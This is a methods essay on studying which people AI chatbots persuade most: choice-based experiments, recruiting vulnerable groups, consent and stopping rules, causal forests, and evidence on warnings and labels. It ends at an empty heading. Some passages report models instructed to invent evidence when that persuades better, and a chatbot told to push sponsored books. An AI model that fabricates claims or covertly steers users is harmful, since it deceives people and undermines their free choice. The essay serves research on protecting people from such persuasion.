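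A referee of the *Nature* study worried that people who choose to spend several minutes talking with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments, so the experiment would overstate persuasion in a real campaign. Rand and colleagues agreed that people who join panels and pick studies involving AI may show larger effects than those who don't. They added that campaigns would find it hard to get voters to talk to a chatbot, especially the other side's supporters, whose views shifted most. Panels could still miss vulnerable people. If a panel contained too many fairly open-minded people and too few extremely persuadable ones, the average effect would be too high and the tail of very large effects too small.

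Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, criticise the field's reliance on "enforced exposure" and ask what people think of such conversations. They gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom a description of a campaign contact, varying whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade and whether a human or an AI chatbot made the contact. In both countries, people found persuasive contact less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than informative contact, and judged AI contact more harshly than human contact.

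Stated willingness to take part was less affected. Using AI made no clear difference to it in either country, and a persuasive aim lowered it only in the UK. So people may disapprove of a campaign chatbot and still talk to it, although participants were responding to a description, not a real invitation.

People can also have these conversations without a campaign inviting them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics. It therefore matters whether the people who talk most are also the easiest to persuade. Suppose 10% of people would choose such conversations and would move 20 points, while the other 90% would move 8.2 points if they were made to take part. An experiment that assigned conversations to everyone would measure an average movement of 9.4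 points, less than half the movement among the people who would choose to have them.

### Letting some participants choose

Researchers can estimate the effect of a persuasive conversation on people who would choose it by randomly assigning participants to the persuasive AI, a control chat, or a choice between the two. Let $M_1$, $M_0$ and $M_C$ be the average attitudes afterwards in these three groups, and let $q$ be the share of the choice group who pick the persuasive AI.

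People who pick the control chat have the same experience in the choice arm as they would in the control arm. Any difference between those two arms must therefore come from the people who pick the AI, and the same reasoning applies to the other pair of arms:

$$\tau_{\text{choosers}} = \frac{M_C - M_0}{q} \qquad\qquad \tau_{\text{others}} = \frac{M_1 - M_C}{1-q}$$

Suppose the average attitude score is 59.4 in the AI arm, 50 in the control arm and 53 in the choice arm, where 20% of participants pick the AI. The choice arm scores 3 points higher than the control arm because of that 20%, so the AI's effect on people who would choose it is 3/0.2 = 15 points. The AI arm scores another 6.4 points higher because the remaining 80% also use the AI, which gives an effect of 6.4/0.8 = 8 points for them. These estimates assume that having a choice doesn't itself change anyone's attitude.

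The resulting estimate is less precise, because dividing by 0.2 makes the standard error five times as large. With 1,000 people in each arm and a standard deviation of 16 points, the 95% confidence interval around the 15-point estimate runs from about 8 to 22 points.

Researchers can spend less by asking all 3,000 people which conversation they would prefer and then assigning them at random regardless of their answers. The interval for the 600 who say they would choose the AI is about 12.4 to 17.6. But people don't always do what they say they would, and someone who asks for one conversation and gets the other may be annoyed. Either way, the design covers only choices among panel members who have already agreed to a paid study.

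### Looking outside the panel

Oversampling works well when a group is rare in the population but joins survey panels at the normal rate, and badly when the group avoids panels. If a group makes up 2% of the population but only 0.2% of panel members, finding 500 of them means screening about 250,000 people, nearly six times as many as took part in the Levers study. Those 500 would also be the members willing and able to take surveys, who may be the least vulnerable.

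Clinics, adult literacy classes, housing associations and charities that visit isolated people can reach the others. With 300 people recruited this way, half randomly assigned to the AI and half to the control chat, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference from the panel's average effect. With the 154 participations in the Levers example, they could reliably detect only a difference of 12 points or more.

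Each recruit takes far more work, however. Someone has to win the organisation's trust, explain the study in person, and perhaps sit with people who can't type easily. Reading the messages aloud might make the study accessible to people with poor literacy, but it also means they are no longer having a purely written conversation. If clinic patients change their views more than panel members do, the cause could be their condition, the room or the helper beside them. Researchers can reduce this problem by recruiting a comparison group from the same neighbourhoods and testing everyone in the same way. They also need to recruit in more than one way, because patients at a clinic are already getting help, and the people at greatest risk may not be.

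A longer follow-up can catch effects that a survey taken minutes after the chat would miss, but it also gives participants more opportunity to drop out. The Levers estimate of how much persuasion remained after a month covers only people who answered both times. People with the least stable lives are probably the hardest to reach again. Researchers would have to budget for several attempts to reach each person, follow the control group just as closely, and keep contact details for people who may have told a chatbot something very private.

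### Persuading people who may be fragile

Excluding vulnerable people from persuasion experiments spares them the risks of the study, but they can still encounter persuasive chatbots elsewhere. Excluding them may also lead others to assume that a reassuring result from a healthier sample applies to everyone. Including them raises the question of what researchers can ethically try to persuade them to believe.

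The safest approach is to pick a belief that wouldn't hurt anyone who adopted it, for example that a town should plant lime trees instead of plane trees. An experiment on such a topic can show whether isolated people change their views more than others do, but not whether they would accept that they should stop taking their medicine. No responsible researcher would randomly assign anyone to be told that, so evidence about such harm has to come from elsewhere, such as records of ordinary chatbot use.

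Researchers can also require the AI to make only accurate claims, apparently while doing little harm to the research. For nearly 1,900 participants in the second Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. The model made more inaccurate claims than it did with the ordinary fact-based instructions, but it was no more persuasive (a difference of −0.73 points, P = 0.157).

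Consent is harder to handle. The Levers consent form stated that participants might talk with an AI, but they learned only afterwards that it had been trying to persuade them. Telling them earlier would have changed the result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 Levers issues, most of them chosen because persuasion had been strong on them. Telling people before the chat that the AI would try to persuade them made it less persuasive. One version of the notice included the chatbot's exact instructions.

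Fully disclosing a chatbot's aim produces a smaller effect than a chatbot with a hidden aim would have. As a compromise, researchers can tell participants in both arms that they will learn the study's purpose only at the end, and let them decline on that basis. People in a crisis or with serious cognitive problems may not be able to weigh this offer, and the study should exclude those who can't.

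A debriefing doesn't undo the persuasion. The Levers debriefing explained the AI's purpose, encouraged people to reflect on any change in their views, and reminded them that they could withdraw their answers. It warned that such models can be inaccurate but didn't correct particular claims, and more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Some participants may have kept their new views for good reasons, but researchers who work with vulnerable people should correct every false claim individually, then repeat the attitude questions to check whether the correction worked.

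The timing of the debrief also involves a trade-off. In the *Nature* study, Rand and colleagues debriefed participants before election day to avoid influencing real votes, so they had self-reports instead of data on voting behaviour. Waiting a month to debrief participants would give a cleaner measure of lasting effects, but some would believe false claims in the meantime.

Finally, researchers need to set *stopping rules* before the study begins. One kind ends a single conversation. If a participant mentions self-harm or becomes very distressed, the software stops the chat and a trained person takes over. Another kind pauses the whole study. Suppose 2% of people become distressed in a control chat, and researchers pause the study if they see four or more cases among the first 50 people who talk to the persuasive AI. If the AI is no worse than the control chat, they have about a 2% chance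 of pausing needlessly. If it distresses 10% of people, they have a 75% chance of pausing by the 50th person. Pausing at three cases would catch more real problems but also cause more false alarms.

When a safety rule ends a conversation early, the participant may never answer the final questions. Researchers should therefore count the stop itself as an outcome and compare how often it happens in the two arms. Otherwise the rule would remove from the data the people they made a special effort to recruit.

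## Searching many traits at once with causal forests

Researchers who have no hypothesis about which of a dozen traits matters can use a *causal forest*, a machine-learning method that estimates the subgroup effect $\tau(x)$, the average effect among people with any given combination of measured traits $x$. Researchers don't have to choose cut-offs, and the method can detect combinations, such as high trust among young people, that separate tests of each trait would miss. But it ranks traits and people even when the effect is the same for everyone, so researchers have to check the ranking on people whose data it wasn't fitted to.

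### How a forest works

A forest consists of many decision trees. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), an economics paper about the euro, sets out the standard recipe. To grow one tree, the software draws a random sample of participants and looks for the trait and cut-off that best separate people with large average effects from people with small ones. It then splits each of the two groups again, and continues until the groups, called leaves, are small. A common way to score a split is

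$$p(1-p)\,(\hat\tau_L - \hat\tau_R)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of people on one side of the split and $\hat\tau_L$ and $\hat\tau_R$ are the estimated effects on the two sides. Here are three possible splits of a made-up sample with an average effect of 10 points:

| Split | Shares | Effects in points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI above or below 50 | 50% and 50% | 15 and 5 | 25.0 |
| Under 30 or older | 25% and 75% | 16 and 8 | 12.0 |
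| A rare trait, present or absent | 1% and 99% | 60 and 9.5 | 25.2 |

The score depends on the size of the groups as well as the gap between them. A split that separates 1% of participants from the rest needs a gap of about 50 points to score as high as an even split with a 10-point gap.

A search like this will find gaps that aren't real. Suppose a tree tries splitting 400 people at the median of each of 19 unrelated traits, none of which affects persuasion. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 16 points, the largest of the 19 gaps has an even chance of exceeding 6.7 points.

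Most forests therefore use *honest* estimation. Half of a tree's sample determines the splits, and the other half provides the estimated effect in each leaf. A gap that arose by chance in the first half will average zero in the second. However, each step has only half the data. *Honesty in Causal Forests* finds that honest estimation can make estimates of individual treatment effects less accurate, especially when effects vary a lot and the dataset is large enough to detect the variation. Researchers who turn it off for this reason need a separate test sample even more.

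A single tree can change completely if a few people leave the sample, so the software grows hundreds or thousands of trees and combines them. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (2019) describes the result as a weighted comparison. To estimate the effect for someone with traits $x$, the software compares treated and control participants, giving more weight to people who resemble that person:

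$$\hat\tau(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,(Y_i - \hat m(X_i))\,(T_i - e)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,(T_i - e)^2}$$

The weight $\alpha_i(x)$ reflects how often person $i$ lands in the same leaf as someone with traits $x$. A separate forest predicts person $i$'s attitude, $\hat m(X_i)$, without data on which conversation they had. The chance of being assigned to the persuasive AI is $e$. Predictions for people in the sample are *out of bag*, meaning each one uses only the trees grown without that person.

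Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, proved that these estimates converge on the true $\tau(x)$ as the sample grows, and showed how to calculate confidence intervals for them. In their simulations, forests were much more powerful than older methods that match each person with similar people, especially when many traits were irrelevant. The proof assumes that nothing outside the measured traits influences both who gets the treatment and how they respond. Random assignment to the conversation guarantees this, but a trait the forest splits on may not be what causes the effect to differ.

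### Checking the predictions

The people with the highest predicted effects have higher predicted effects than everyone else by definition, so that gap isn't evidence that the predictions are accurate. Researchers need to check the predictions against outcomes from people whose data wasn't used to train the forest.

One way is a *calibration test*. With equal arms, researchers fit

$$Y_i - \hat m(X_i) = a\,\bar\tau\,(T_i - \tfrac12) + b\,(\hat\tau_i - \bar\tau)(T_i - \tfrac12) + \varepsilon_i$$

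where $\hat\tau_i$ is the predicted effect for person $i$ and $\bar\tau$ is the mean prediction. If $b$ is 1, the predicted differences between people are about the right size. If it is 0.3, two people with predicted effects of 5 and 15 points differ by about 3 points on average, not 10. If $b$ isn't clearly above zero, there is no good evidence that the forest has found anything.

It's often easier to see this by sorting the held-out people into fifths by predicted effect and comparing treated people with controls in each fifth. In this invented example, the same predictions lead to two very different results:

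| Fifth of held-out people | Predicted effect | Actual effect if the forest found real differences | Actual effect if it found noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Second | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Third | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Fourth | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Highest | 16 | 14 | 9 |

Real estimates are noisier than those in the table. With 1,000 held-out people and a standard deviation of 16 points, the estimate for each fifth has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. A study this size would reliably detect a gap between the top and bottom fifths only if the gap were at least 9 points, the same as in the table. Researchers can use everyone's data by swapping the training and test samples and combining the results, but they should repeat this with several random splits in case one gives a favorable result by chance.

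A third check asks whether choosing people by their predicted effects works better than choosing them at random. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) proposes a family of measures for this. Take the share $q$ of people with the highest predictions and compare their average effect with everyone's:

$$\text{TOC}(q) = E[\tau_i \mid \text{top } q] - E[\tau_i]$$

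In the table, the top fifth moves 4.6 points more than average if the differences are real, and 0.4 points less if they're noise. Researchers combine these gains over all values of $q$ into a rank-weighted average treatment effect and test whether it's above zero.

This check works for any ranking, so researchers can compare a forest with a single question about trust or loneliness. If the single question ranks people as well as the forest does, the other traits aren't adding much. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules* applied the measures to two blood pressure trials, SPRINT and ACCORD-BP, and found no significant evidence that effects varied. In a large marketing trial, it found robust evidence that the effects of some digital advertising campaigns varied.

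### The *Nature* election experiments

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) includes causal forests for Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned people to a three-round conversation with an AI supporting one of the two main candidates. Participants rated their preference between the candidates before and after the conversation, from 0 (strongly for one) to 100 (strongly for the other).

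| Election | Participants | Conditions besides the candidate | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2024 | 2,306 | Policy or personal characteristics | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canadian federal, 2025 | 1,530 | Standard instructions or no facts | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish presidential, 2025 | 2,118 | Standard, no facts, no personalisation or no specific instructions | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |

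The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard instructions. Telling the AI not to use facts reduced the effect by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland.

None of these experiments had a neutral control chat. The 10.0-point figure for Canada is the gap between people who talked to the AI supporting Pierre Poilievre and people who talked to the one supporting Mark Carney. If each AI moved people equally far, each moved them about 5 points, so the figure isn't comparable with the Levers average of 9.4. Using this gap also affects who appears persuadable, because someone who starts at 50 can move in either direction but someone who starts at 0 can only move up. A trait that is common among undecided voters could therefore be associated with a larger gap even if it doesn't make people easier to persuade.

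Participants' expectations could also matter, particularly for findings about trust. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But the instructions listed by Lin and colleagues said the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and described the AI as neutral and non-judgemental. People who already trusted AI may have been more likely to believe that description.

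### What the forests show about trust and age

According to the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues added causal forests after a referee asked whether some demographic groups were more susceptible than others. The referee then objected that the paper presented exploratory plots as confirmed findings, so Lin and colleagues labelled the plots exploratory and post hoc.

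In Canada, trust in AI was the most important of 19 traits, with larger effects among people who trusted it more. In Poland, age was the most important of 18, with smaller effects among older people. Lin and colleagues told the referee that they found no evidence of differences by gender, education or race. They also said that effects were consistently larger among people with greater trust in AI and smaller among people with greater political involvement, but still significant among people with low trust.

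These traits are reasonable leads for a new experiment, but the evidence for them is fairly weak. A trait's importance score measures how often the trees split on it, weighted by the depth of the split. A trait counted as important if its score was above the mean for all traits. Unless every score is identical, at least one trait will always be above the mean, so the software could have produced a similar list from random numbers.

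Split counts also tend to favour traits with many possible values. Trust has up to 100 possible cut-offs on a 0–100 scale and age has dozens, while a trait with two categories has only one. Trust and age would therefore tend to score higher than two-category traits even if no trait mattered. For the same reason, a low score for gender isn't good evidence that men and women respond alike.

The Canadian causal forest used only people in the standard condition, and the matching regression included 766 of them. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 18 points after adjusting for initial preferences. With all 766 people split at the median of trust, the smallest detectable difference in effect between the two groups would be about 7 points. But Lin and colleagues estimated the plotted effects on a separate test sample. If that sample was half of the 766, the smallest detectable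 difference would be about 10 points, as large as the average effect.

Very few of the 766 Canadians in the study trusted AI a great deal. The group's trust scores averaged 42, with a standard deviation of 17. If the scores followed a normal curve, only about nine people would have scored above 80. The plot can therefore show little about people with extreme trust in AI, who are the focus of concern.

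Trust varied much more in Poland, with a standard deviation of 27 points, and the forest there used more people (1,061). If trust mattered equally in both countries, it should have been easier to detect in Poland, but age ranked first there. Poland therefore didn't replicate the Canadian result. That doesn't refute the result, because trust could have had a similar effect in Poland and still ranked below age.

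The two forests also used different kinds of data. For Poland, Lin and colleagues combined the standard condition with the one that gave the AI no specific instructions. They left out the condition without personalisation, although its average effect was just as close to that of the standard condition. They may have had a good reason, but they had not committed to this choice in advance.

Each plot shows how the predicted effect changes with one trait while every other trait stays at its median, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination of traits. For example, if trust raised the effect by 20 points only among people under 30, the plot for trust would be flat if the median age were 30 or older. The error bars also don't test whether the effect differs between people with high and low trust. That requires a confidence interval for the difference itself.

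*Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning* concluded from a case study of the returns to education that tools for explaining ordinary predictive models may not carry over well to causal forests. One difficulty is that researchers never observe the individual effect a causal forest predicts, so they can't check it directly, as they could check a predicted exam mark against the real one. This makes the checks on held-out people especially important. The supplement's section on the forests contains only the plots, without a calibration test or a comparison of groups sorted by predicted effect.

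Lin and colleagues did test one related trait directly, everyday use of LLMs. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who refereed the study and later wrote a commentary on it, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), had asked whether regular users respond differently, so the new experiments in Canada and Poland included a question about use. The estimated interaction was 2.4 points in Canada (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 5.0) and 0.8 in Poland (−2.6 to 4.2).

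Lin and colleagues concluded that LLM habits were not a key moderator. They may be right, but the results don't rule out sizeable moderation. If the estimates are per standard deviation of use, as their other regressions suggest, the Canadian interval allows a 10-point difference in effect between people one standard deviation above the mean and people one standard deviation below it.

### Voting intentions and chosen topics

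The election experiments also compared people who were certain to vote with people who weren't. Among Harris supporters who gave their chance of voting as less than 100%, those who talked to the pro-Harris AI ended up 5.2 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the pro-Trump AI. Among those already at 100%, the difference was 0.5 points. The pattern was similar for Trump supporters, with differences of 4.0 and 0.8 points in favour of the pro-Trump AI. The less certain voters look more persuadable, but voters who started at 100% could not go any higher.

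In Canada, some subgroup figures are change scores, which are harder to interpret. After talking to the pro-Carney AI, Carney supporters who started below 100% rose by 5.4 points and those at 100% fell by 1.2. But across all Carney supporters, the pro-Carney AI raised the chance of voting by only 0.5 points more than the pro-Poilievre AI did (−1.7 to 2.7). People who start at the top of a scale can only stay there or fall, while people who start lower often drift up. Lin and colleagues suggest this explanation, known as *regression to the mean*, for a similar fall in Poland.

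They also plot effects in Canada and Poland by the policy issue discussed. Participants had picked the issue that mattered most to them, so if conversations about healthcare moved people further than conversations about immigration, the reason could be the subject or the people who chose it. The estimates are imprecise, because an issue needed only 30 participants to get its own estimate. With the Canadian standard deviation, a group of 30 has a margin of error of about 13 points.

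### Three estimates from Massachusetts

In a fourth experiment, Lin and colleagues asked people about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a week before the vote in November 2024. They divided participants by their initial support on a 0–100 scale and gave each group a different pair of conversations:

| Initial support | Comparison | People | Estimate in points (95% confidence interval) |
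|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 (strong opponents) | "Vote yes" AI against control chat | 99 | +14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| 20 to 80 (middle group) | "Vote yes" AI against "vote no" AI | 193 | +22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Above 80 (strong supporters) | "Vote no" AI against control chat | 209 | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

The middle group's 22.7 points combine the movements caused by two opposing AIs. If both AIs moved the group equally far, each moved it by about 11 points, less than the strong opponents moved. Or the "vote yes" AI may have moved it by 20 points and the "vote no" AI by 3. Without a control chat in that group, there's no way to separate the two effects, so the results don't show that the middle group was the most persuadable or that strong supporters were the least.

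Strong opponents and strong supporters are a fairer comparison, since both groups had a control chat and plenty of room to move. Their estimated effects differ in size by 9.3 points (95% confidence interval about 0 to 18.6). Lin and colleagues say in the review file that this difference was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple testing, and that they removed a sentence speculating about it. Even a clear difference could have arisen because the case for legalisation was stronger than the case against, rather than because opponents were easier to persuade. To compare the groups properly, researchers would have to randomly assign the people in each group among all three conversations.

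The strong opponents may also be worth another look because their final attitudes varied so much. The standard errors imply that final attitudes, after adjustment for initial ones, had a standard deviation of about 22 points among strong opponents and 12 among strong supporters. The opponents had all started within 20 points of one another, so some must have moved a long way. A few large conversions could account for much of the average effect if those people had mostly talked to the persuasive AI, but if the control group spread out just as much, ordinary fluctuation better explains the spread. Lin and colleagues have released their quantitative data, so others could compare the two arms.

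### Groups that a forest will miss

A causal forest estimates average effects for people who share measured traits, so even a perfect forest would miss any variation among people whose measured traits are identical. In the earlier example, a hidden 2% move 60 points while everyone else moves 8.4. If the trait that sets the 2% apart isn't in the questionnaire or related to anything that is, the average effect is 9.4 points for every combination of measured traits. The forest would correctly predict 9.4 for everybody, and none of the checks would show any differences.

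Measuring a trait that is only correlated with membership in the hidden group gives limited help in finding it. Suppose 5% of people under 30 belong to the group, but only 1% of older people do, and people under 30 make up a quarter of the sample. The average effects are 11.0 points for the younger people and 8.9 for the older ones. An experiment would need about 10,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting this 2-point difference. Even then, the result would suggest only that young people are slightly more persuadable, and would not reveal that one in twenty of them had changed their minds almost completely.

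Forests are also bad at detecting very small groups, even when the data include the trait that defines them. If each tree draws half of 766 participants and uses honest estimation, about 190 people determine the splits and another 190 provide the estimates. A group that makes up 1% of participants has about two members in each set, and both might be in the same arm. The software normally prevents leaves this small because their estimates would be almost pure noise.

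The two members therefore share a leaf with other people. If those two would move 60 points and the other 18 people would move 8.4, the average effect in the leaf is 13.6. Averaging over many trees brings in more people from outside the group. The forest might then predict 12 or 13 points for someone whose real effect is 60, so a researcher would have little reason to single that person out.

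## Reading the evidence on knowledge and trust in AI

There is plenty of theory about knowledge and persuasion, but it doesn't simply predict that the least informed people are the easiest to persuade. The psychologist William McGuire, and later the political scientist John Zaller in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), split persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message, which means coming across it and taking in what it says, and then has to accept it:

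$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{receive}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{receive})$$

Knowledge affects these steps in opposite ways. People who follow politics come across more messages and understand more of them, but they also know more reasons to reject a message they dislike. Here is a made-up example:

| Political awareness | Receive the message in ordinary life | Accept it if they receive it | Change their minds in ordinary life | Change their minds if everyone receives it |
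|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 60% | 12% | 60% |
| Middle | 60% | 40% | 24% | 40% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

In ordinary life, people with middling political awareness change their views most. An experiment that gets the message through to everyone removes the step of receiving it, so the least aware change most instead. If people with little political knowledge move furthest in a survey, they may still be fairly safe from a campaign that never reaches them, but they would be less safe from a chatbot they already use for other things.

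But an experiment guarantees only that the message appears on the screen, not that people can follow it. If half of the least aware group and 90% of the middle group can follow it, 30% of the least aware group and 36% of the middle group change their minds, so the middle group is ahead again. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared messages from AI and human persuaders in an online quiz. The AI's messages were longer (29 words on average, against 13) and had more difficult words, but a standard readability formula put them at the level of the third or fourth year of school. Levers conversations could be much denser. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation.

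### Knowledge of the subject

Hackenburg and colleagues cite Broockman and Kalla's *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (2023), on the 2020 US presidential election, for the finding that voters are more persuadable when they get information about candidates they know less about. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar candidates has an advantage over comparing informed and uninformed voters, because the same voters, with the same education and interest in politics, can be on both sides of the comparison. But the candidates may differ in other ways, and the finding doesn't show that people who know little about politics in general are easier to persuade than people who know more.

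In a preregistered experiment reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), US voters discussed a policy issue with an LLM and moved 3.5 points on average towards the model's position. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the effect didn't vary detectably with news consumption, interest in politics or familiarity with LLMs. Only the difference by party identification remained significant after correction for multiple tests in the pooled analysis. People moved less when the model argued against their own party.

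That is evidence against a large difference by political awareness, but it is weaker than it seems. News consumption and interest are only stand-ins for knowledge. The 3.5 points are also an average over two very different kinds of conversation. Telling a model to argue one side shifted attitudes by more than 10 points compared with giving it no such instruction, and uninstructed models had no detectable effect. If some conversations persuade no one, including them shrinks any difference between groups. Suppose that only a third of conversations persuade anyone, and that in those conversations people with little interest in politics move 13 points and people with a lot of interest move 7. The difference in the pooled data is then 2 points instead of 6, and detecting it takes about nine times as many people.

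In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI's lead over human persuaders varied with knowledge of the issue. But this could happen if knowledge made the humans more or less effective while the AI's effect stayed the same.

The Levers data from Hackenburg and colleagues would allow a far more powerful test, since they include both political knowledge and trust in AI. But the study's supplement has no section on whether persuasion varied with either trait.

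To select training data, they predicted people's final attitudes from their initial attitudes, the issue, knowledge, trust and other details, then kept the quarter of conversations in which final attitudes most exceeded the prediction. This adjusts for knowledge and trust without testing them as moderators. DiGiuseppe and Robison also measured trust in AI before their experiment and adjusted for it in their analysis of trust afterwards.

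Anyone who runs the missing Levers test must account for guessing, since both knowledge questions had four answer options. A participant who knows neither answer and guesses will get both wrong 56% of the time, one right 38% of the time and both right 6% of the time. If researchers define low knowledge as no correct answers, they will miss 44% of the people who know neither. But they will wrongly include hardly anyone who knows both, and when a trait is rare, it is better to miss some people who have it than to include people who don't.

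The same data could also help separate the two steps in Zaller's account. Across the randomly assigned strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Extra claims should increase persuasion most among people who know little if those people update more, but least if they can't follow a dense argument.

### Knowledge of how AI works

People can know a lot about a political issue but little about AI. In *Biased AI can influence political decision-making*, Fisher and colleagues (2024) had people work with language models with a partisan slant, and found that prior knowledge of AI was weakly correlated with being influenced less.

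A correlation like this can arise even if knowing about AI protects nobody. Suppose that graduates move 5 points and everyone else moves 11, whatever they know about AI. Suppose also that 80% of people who understand AI are graduates, compared with 20% of people who don't. People who understand AI then move 6.2 points on average and the rest move 9.8, but teaching the rest about AI would not change their average. Researchers can adjust for education, but not for every trait that might go along with knowing about AI. If they instead teach a randomly chosen half of the participants about AI, the two halves will differ in other traits only by chance.

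*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment of this kind with 274 US adults from Prolific. Half played LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as an LLM in training, predicting words, imitating good answers and choosing the responses people prefer. The other half watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for a donation to charity, one asked for money for no particular reason, and one recommended "featured" hotels.

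LLMimic reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96), which is a smaller effect than a 42% reduction in the number of people persuaded. In the control group, 32.4% of people paid the chatbot that asked for money without a reason. Applying the overall odds ratio to that figure gives 21.8%, and the ends of the interval give 14% and 32%, so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing. The payments were also imaginary, as Fan and colleagues told participants that nobody would lose any money and asked them to act as if the tasks were real.

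Because participants were randomly assigned, the difference came from either the tutorial or chance, but an effect of the tutorial isn't necessarily an effect of AI literacy. Players reported higher literacy afterwards (55.2 against 51.4). However, Fan and colleagues found no evidence that literacy explained the effect, because people with higher scores were no less likely to be persuaded. The tutorial also included manipulative messages, had players write persuasive ones, and showed how LLMs use emotional appeals, so it may have worked mainly by warning players about persuasion.

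Another possibility is that the tutorial made people less generous whether or not a chatbot tried to persuade them. To rule this out, researchers would also have to assign people at random to a persuasive or a neutral chat, and compare

$$(\bar Y_{\text{tutorial, persuasive}} - \bar Y_{\text{tutorial, neutral}}) - (\bar Y_{\text{video, persuasive}} - \bar Y_{\text{video, neutral}})$$

Everyone in the LLMimic experiment faced a persuasive chatbot, so its results also can't show whether education, AI expertise or trust changed the effect of persuasion. They show only who paid or picked the featured hotel, including people who would have done so anyway. With the type of chatbot held constant, each step up in education was associated with multiplying the odds of doing so by 1.09 (0.88 to 1.36), and each step up in self-rated AI expertise by 0.85 (0.61 to 1.16). Both intervals are compatible with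 no relationship and with a sizeable one.

### Warnings and labels

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning much shorter than a tutorial. They showed a random subset of participants a paragraph explaining that people can prompt LLMs to persuade or manipulate, and that LLMs may present information selectively. In the first of two preregistered studies, participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some of the warnings also revealed which side the AI would take.

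| Experiment | People | Randomised comparison | Estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 274 | LLMimic or video | Odds ratio 0.58 (0.35 to 0.96) |
| Orchinik and Rand, first study | 1,992 | General warning or none | −1.81 points (−2.89 to −0.74) |
| Orchinik and Rand, second study | 1,216 | General warning or none | −3.23 points (−6.51 to 0.04) |
| Orchinik and Rand, second study | 1,216 | Warning that named the AI's side, or none | −3.50 points (−6.93 to −0.06) |

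Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%). The experiments had no neutral chat for comparison, so this is a percentage of the total change from before to after, which includes ordinary drift. The AI nearly always argued against a participant's initial view, and people with strong views tend to drift towards the middle anyway. If 2 points of an 8-point change were drift, a warning that removed 4 points would have cut the total change by half but the persuasion by two-thirds, so the true reduction may be larger than 48%.

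*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also found a large reduction of 6.83 points (4.40 to 9.26) after a notice disclosed the chatbot's purpose. People who saw the notice reported arguing back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative.

A warning that halves the average persuasive effect doesn't necessarily help the people who most need protection. If 95 people would move 8 points without a warning and five would move 48, the average is 10. If the warning reduces the movement of the 95 to 2.7 points and has no effect on the five, the average falls to about 5. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in the effect of warnings across topics and studies, but the effect could still vary across people. Researchers could test whether warnings protect people who know little about AI by measuring that knowledge beforehand and estimating its interaction with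 the warning.

Disclosure did much less to change what people chose in an online bookshop. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book to keep. One book in five, picked at random, was "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2% did. When the researchers warned people about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, the figure was 55.5%.

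The researchers had predicted that labels would help, but the 5.7-point reduction wasn't statistically significant. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1, before correction for multiple comparisons. Since 20% of participants would pick a sponsored book by chance, the chatbot added about 41 points. The largest reduction in the interval is less than a third of that, so a halving like the one in the political studies is unlikely here.

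One reason may be that a sponsored book can still be good, and taking it cost these readers nothing. Many may also not have taken in the label, which it needed them to do to have any effect. With the labels, people averaged only 35.1% on a measure of how accurately they identified the promoted products.

Comparing shoppers who noticed the promotion with those who didn't wouldn't show who was vulnerable. Noticing isn't a moderator, because a hard sell that puts someone off a book may also make them notice the promotion. In the condition with open persuasion but no labels, 22.3% said they had noticed some bias. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five AI models they used in any condition, but that leaves open whether the shoppers differed from one another.

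### Trust in AI

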